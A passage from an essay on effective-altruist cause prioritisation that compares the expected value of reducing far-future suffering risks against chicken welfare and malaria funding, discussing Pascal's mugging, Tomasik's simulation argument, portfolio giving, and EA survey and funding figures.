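suffering averted per $1 million = probability of the bad future × person-years of suffering in it × fraction of the risk that $1 million removes

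All inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with 10^15 person-years of extreme suffering, equivalent to a trillion minds suffering for 1,000 years. If a $1 million grant removes one billionth of that risk, it averts 0.01 × 10^15 × 10^-9 = 10,000 person-years of suffering on average.

For comparison, a 2019 estimate quoted in Birnbaum's *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (2026) is that each dollar spent on campaigns pressing companies to treat chickens better affects between 9 and 120 years of chickens' lives. At ten years per dollar, $1 million improves ten million chicken-years. If improving 10,000 chicken-years matters as much as preventing one person-year of extreme suffering, spending $1 million on these campaigns does as much good as preventing 1,000 person-years of such suffering.

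GiveWell's figure of $4,000 per life implies that $1 million spent on malaria medicine saves 250 lives. If saving a life matters as much as preventing four person-years of extreme suffering, this gives the same benchmark of 1,000 person-years per $1 million. Both exchange rates are invented moral judgements. The table shows how the estimate for s-risk work changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

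| Change to the example | Person-years averted per $1 million | Fraction of the risk $1 million must remove to match the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| The bad future contains 10^10 person-years of suffering | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The bad future has a 0.01% chance | 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| $1 million removes one trillionth of the risk | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
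| The grant has a 45% chance of an equally large backfire | 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

In the last row, the grant has a 55% chance of removing a billionth of the risk and a 45% chance of adding as much, so the average benefit is a tenth of 10,000, or 1,000 person-years. If the chance of adding risk were 50%, the average benefit would be zero, and if it were higher, the grant would do harm on average. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, wrote that on many questions about the far future he was only about 53% confident of having a good effect rather than a bad one. At 53%, the average benefit would be 6% of the original figure, or 600 person-years, which is below the benchmark.

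The benchmark may need a discount too. Tomasik thought one could be 75% confident about whether some actions would reduce wild-animal populations in the short run. If the chicken campaigns had a 75% chance of helping and a 25% chance of doing equal harm, their expected benefit would fall from 1,000 person-years to 500, and s-risk work would be slightly ahead again.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

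Estimates of the amount of suffering at stake vary the most. Birnbaum mentions estimates of 10^54 to 10^58 future individuals, most of them digital, while anyone who thinks computers can't feel would put the number of digital victims at zero. Someone who sees a 10% chance that 10^15 person-years of suffering are at stake and a 90% chance that 10^10 are still gets an average of about 1,000 person-years averted, almost all of it from the larger, less likely figure.

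Surveys of researchers offer some guidance on whether digital minds will exist, but not on whether vast numbers of them will suffer. Physics limits how many minds computers could run, but that limit is little help in estimating how many minds people will choose to run. No one has measured what fraction of the risk $1 million would remove.

The assumption that $1 million removes one billionth of the risk may seem cautious or optimistic, depending on how it is expressed. At that rate, eliminating the risk would cost $1 quadrillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. If $1 billion of good research could instead remove 1% of the risk, each $1 million would remove an average of one part in 100,000, and the grant would avert 100 million person-years rather than 10,000. The chicken campaigns have a track record, but how much a chicken's suffering counts relative to a person's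 remains a matter of judgement.

The number of future minds matters less when comparing the prevention of far-future suffering with work on humanity's survival, because a larger future raises the stakes for both. That comparison depends mainly on relative probabilities, moral weights and tractability.

Birnbaum thinks a fully quantitative ranking of digital minds against other causes would probably be fairly uninformative at this stage. He had expected digital minds to be a top cause, but after a conference on AI consciousness he concluded that people are less able to influence the outcome than he had thought. He still doesn't want donors to rely on instinct. Even a rough calculation helps two people find out whether they disagree about the number of victims, the chance of a backfire, or what a grant can achieve.

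### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

In the original example, the chance that the grant prevents the bad future is 1% × one billionth, or one in 100 billion. Many people think it is a mistake to base funding decisions on such a small chance, however large the stakes.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks you for $5 and claims to have powers from outside our universe that can save an enormous number of lives. You are almost certain the stranger is lying. But if the probability you assign to the claim doesn't fall as the promised number of lives rises, the stranger can name a number so large that paying has a higher expected value than refusing.

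Tomasik considers giving priority to the far future a mild case of Pascal's mugging, because the claims behind it are vastly more likely to be true than the mugger's. He thinks the chance of success may be only a few orders of magnitude lower than in near-term work. Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase, has complained that people apply it to any charity with high stakes, even if its chance of success isn't low. The comparison fits a one in 100 billion chance much better than a one in 1,000 chance.

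Robin Hanson suggested a way to resist the mugger without ignoring small probabilities. If a world contains a huge number of people, they can't all have sole control over everyone else's fate, so the chance that any one person has it should shrink as the number grows. If it shrinks in exact proportion, the expected number of people you can help stays the same however many the mugger promises. In the worked example, making the number of victims a thousand times larger would make the chance of helping them a thousand times smaller. Yudkowsky objected that such a rule might force you to keep doubting that you had great influence, however strong the evidence.

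A simpler rule is to treat any probability below one in a million as zero. But suppose 1,000 donors can each fund a separate project with a one in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Under this rule, each donor acting alone would refuse, but the donors acting as a group would take the projects seriously, because together they have about a one in 10,000 chance of success. The decision depends on how we group the donations, even though the projects and their effects stay the same.

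Another option is to limit how much any outcome can count. If suffering beyond 10^12 person-years added nothing to the badness of a future, the grant in the original example would be worth only ten person-years, and the chicken campaigns would do far more good. But the limit implies that reducing a catastrophe from 10^15 person-years of torture to 10^12 would achieve nothing. If each extra victim instead counted for less than the last, but always for something, this problem would be smaller but would remain.

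Another argument favors accepting the long shot. Most people would choose a 99% chance of saving a million lives over saving 1,000 for certain. They might then accept a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion, and so on. If each step keeps 99% of the previous probability, the chance of saving anybody is about one in ten billion after about 2,300 steps. Someone who finds every step appealing but refuses the final gamble has to explain where the sequence went wrong, or deny that a series of improvements must lead to a better option.

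Both rejecting expected value and following it in every case have drawbacks. A donor might reasonably follow it when the probabilities have some evidence behind them and hold back when nearly all the value comes from a guess. That policy would allow spending on rare but well-understood disasters, such as a pandemic, while limiting how much the donor spends because of an arbitrary estimate of future population.

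### Tomasik's simulation argument

Tomasik argues that the far future may matter less, relative to the present, than its size suggests, because we might be living in a simulation. Advanced civilisations could simulate planets like ours, for example to study how other civilisations develop. The computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones, so most simulated Earths would probably not last long. People on those Earths would have no far future to influence, but they could still help the people and animals around them.

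Suppose there are three simulated Earths for each real one, each with a copy of you who makes the same decisions as you. If you work on the far future, all four of you do, but only the one on the real Earth can succeed. If you help those nearby, all four can succeed. With 999 simulated Earths for each real one, a donor who funds the chicken campaigns effectively funds them 1,000 times, averting the equivalent of a million person-years. If the donor funds s-risk work instead, the total stays at 10,000 person-years because only one of the Earths has a far future.

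Tomasik's formula compares the value of the two kinds of work:

far-future value ÷ near-term value = (T × D) ÷ (E/N + F)

- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of experience in the far future, which may be more intense or easier to control. He used 10,000.
- D is a discount for the difficulty of having the intended effect so far ahead. He used 0.001, partly because later generations may undo what we do.
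- E/N is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, divided by the average amount that a civilisation's computers will produce. He thought it might be below 10^-30.
- F is roughly the share of all that computer-generated experience that belongs to simulations of planets about to colonise space. He used one in a million.

E/N is too small to matter here, so the ratio is 10,000 × 0.001 ÷ 0.000001, or ten million. Tomasik therefore still found far-future work much more valuable. If there were no such simulations, F would be zero and, with E/N at 10^-30, the ratio would be 10^31. Allowing for simulations therefore reduces the far future's advantage by a factor of 10^24.

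Different guesses could reverse the ranking. If future experience were no more intense or controllable than ours (T = 1) and 1% of it belonged to these simulations, near-term work would be ten times as valuable as far-future work. Tomasik called it premature to conclude that far-future work dominates, although he thought it would probably still rank higher after further study.

The argument holds even for a donor who thinks there is only a 1% chance that we live in a simulation. The extra expected value of near-term work is then about 1% of what it would be if the donor were certain, so the ratio rises from ten million to about a billion, which is still far below 10^31.

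Some people find the argument too strange to guide donations. Tomasik replied that it is also strange to think we can steer the computers of a civilisation spread across galaxies. Others doubt that simulated people are conscious, but this objection also weakens the case for focusing on the far future, since most of the expected victims there are digital. A donor who accepted it would count only biological people and animals, whose numbers are much smaller.

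A more awkward objection applies to reducing suffering by having fewer wild animals. If a simulated Earth then needs less computing power, its owners might run more of them, each with its own suffering animals. Tomasik found this worrying, though he noted that the owners might need only a certain number of simulations or use the spare capacity for something less painful. Giving a child malaria medicine does not obviously raise this problem.

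### Why a portfolio can be reasonable

Tomasik favoured a mix of near-term work, far-future work and research on how to choose between them, but accepted that someone who simply maximised expected value might do mostly far-future work. The mix is easiest to defend for a whole movement, because once the best projects in a cause are funded, the remaining ones are less valuable.

Suppose the first $1 million for s-risk work averts 10,000 person-years of suffering and each further million averts half as much as the last. The second million averts 5,000, the third 2,500, the fourth 1,250 and the fifth 625. If the chicken campaigns could keep averting the equivalent of 1,000 person-years per million, a movement with $10 million should spend $4 million on s-risks and $6 million on chickens. If an s-risk fund can't find good projects, the chicken campaigns might become the better use of the next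 million much sooner.

A $30,000 donation is too small to change the returns much, so diminishing returns give the donor little reason to split it. In *Propose a debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) invited EA Forum users to suggest subjects. One user proposed the statement that individual donors shouldn't diversify, arguing that giving everything to the best option does the most for those who receive help. Another replied that donors may be unsure which moral view is right, for instance about whether animals matter as much as people.

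The proposer answered that such uncertainty is no reason to split a donation, because part of the money would go to the option with less expected impact. That follows if the donor puts all the moral views on one scale and maximises the total, but the donor could use other rules. In a "moral marketplace", the donor divides the budget among the views and spends each share on the option that is best according to that view. If the shares match the donor's credences, a donor with 30% credence in a suffering-focused view might put $9,000 towards s-risks and $21,000 towards survival.

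Another rule chooses whatever is best for the least satisfied view, however implausible that view is. The proposer objected that anyone could then redirect a donor's money by inventing a theory, such as one in which a shrimp deity tortures people for eternity unless donors give everything to shrimp. This is a form of Pascal's mugging, and a marketplace avoids it by giving an absurd theory almost no money.

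People with different values can also gain by cooperating. Suppose one donor wants to prevent extreme suffering, another wants humanity to survive, and each has $1 million to spend. Each can fund a favourite project worth 10 units by that donor's own standards and nothing by the other's. Or each can fund work that helps both causes, such as making conflict between AI developers less likely, where every $1 million spent is worth 7 units to each donor. Each donor gets 14 units if both fund the shared work, compared with 10 if both fund their favourites.

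Such a bargain requires trust, since either donor would do better by letting the other fund the shared project while spending their own money on their favourite. They could solve this by paying into a joint fund. The shared project also has to be worth more than half as much to each donor as that donor's favourite, so a suitable one may not exist.

These reasons support including s-risk work in a donor's giving without first proving that it beats everything else, and keeping its share small while good projects are scarce. They don't justify giving every cause an equal share.

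### What effective altruists believe and fund

Since 2022, the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in the movement, has included a question on whether most expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. About 47% of respondents disagreed and 22% agreed, apparently in the 2024 round. The average answer changed by only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024.

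The most engaged respondents were almost evenly split, with 33.6% disagreeing and 32.7% agreeing. Among those who rated AI risks a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed. A person could agree without putting s-risks first, because they might expect most digital minds to be happy or doubt that a donation could help the ones that suffer.

Respondents to the 2024 survey were also fairly comfortable with projects that have a small chance of a large impact. On average, though, they were neutral about ignoring risk altogether if that raised the odds of having no impact. When asked how to divide the movement's resources, they gave an average of about 37% to people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals in the near term.

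Votes on the EA Forum are a less reliable guide, because people choose whether to take part. In October 2024, 564 users rated their agreement that an extra $100 million would do more good for animal welfare than for global health. The average was 0.70 on a scale from 0 (fully disagree) to 1 (fully agree). In July 2024, more than 550 people voted on whether AI welfare should be a priority, which the organisers defined as receiving at least 5% of the movement's unrestricted talent and funding. During the week of the vote, 53 of them moved their answer by at least a quarter of the scale.

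In March 2025, participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* debated whether it was better at the margin to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to improve the futures in which we survive. The organisers defined "our" to include any intelligent life that originates on Earth. One participant thought the chance of extinction in that sense was much less than 1% this century. An AI system that replaced humanity might count as a survivor, so someone could vote for improving the future and still care a lot about keeping humans alive.

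A year later, participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* voted on the claim that if artificial general intelligence goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. One participant in the discussion thread *AGI & Animals* (2026) saw "a bit of a majority" against the claim in the final vote, with a good deal of uncertainty. Many voters apparently doubted that a good outcome for humans would be enough to protect other minds, which is also a central worry for people who work on s-risks.

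A larger share of spending goes to global health than survey respondents preferred. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, gives rough estimates of where money raised or granted by organisations in the movement went in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell accounted for about 80% of it, so the table also shows the split without them.

| Cause | All organisations | Without Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
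|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 40% |
| Reducing global catastrophic risks | 30% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 10% |

Moore estimates that the share of funding for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, but that it fell from 30% to 20% if the two largest organisations are excluded. Trends like these are uncertain. The first version of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* reported a steady fall in the movement's grants since 2022, but its author withdrew that conclusion after adding more funders. Commenters also pointed out that many grant-makers support the same charities without belonging to the movement.

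The breakdown has no separate line for s-risks or digital minds. The largest organisation in Moore's review moved more than $1 billion in 2025. The two main s-risk organisations' combined fundraising target for 2026 was less than 0.06% of that amount.
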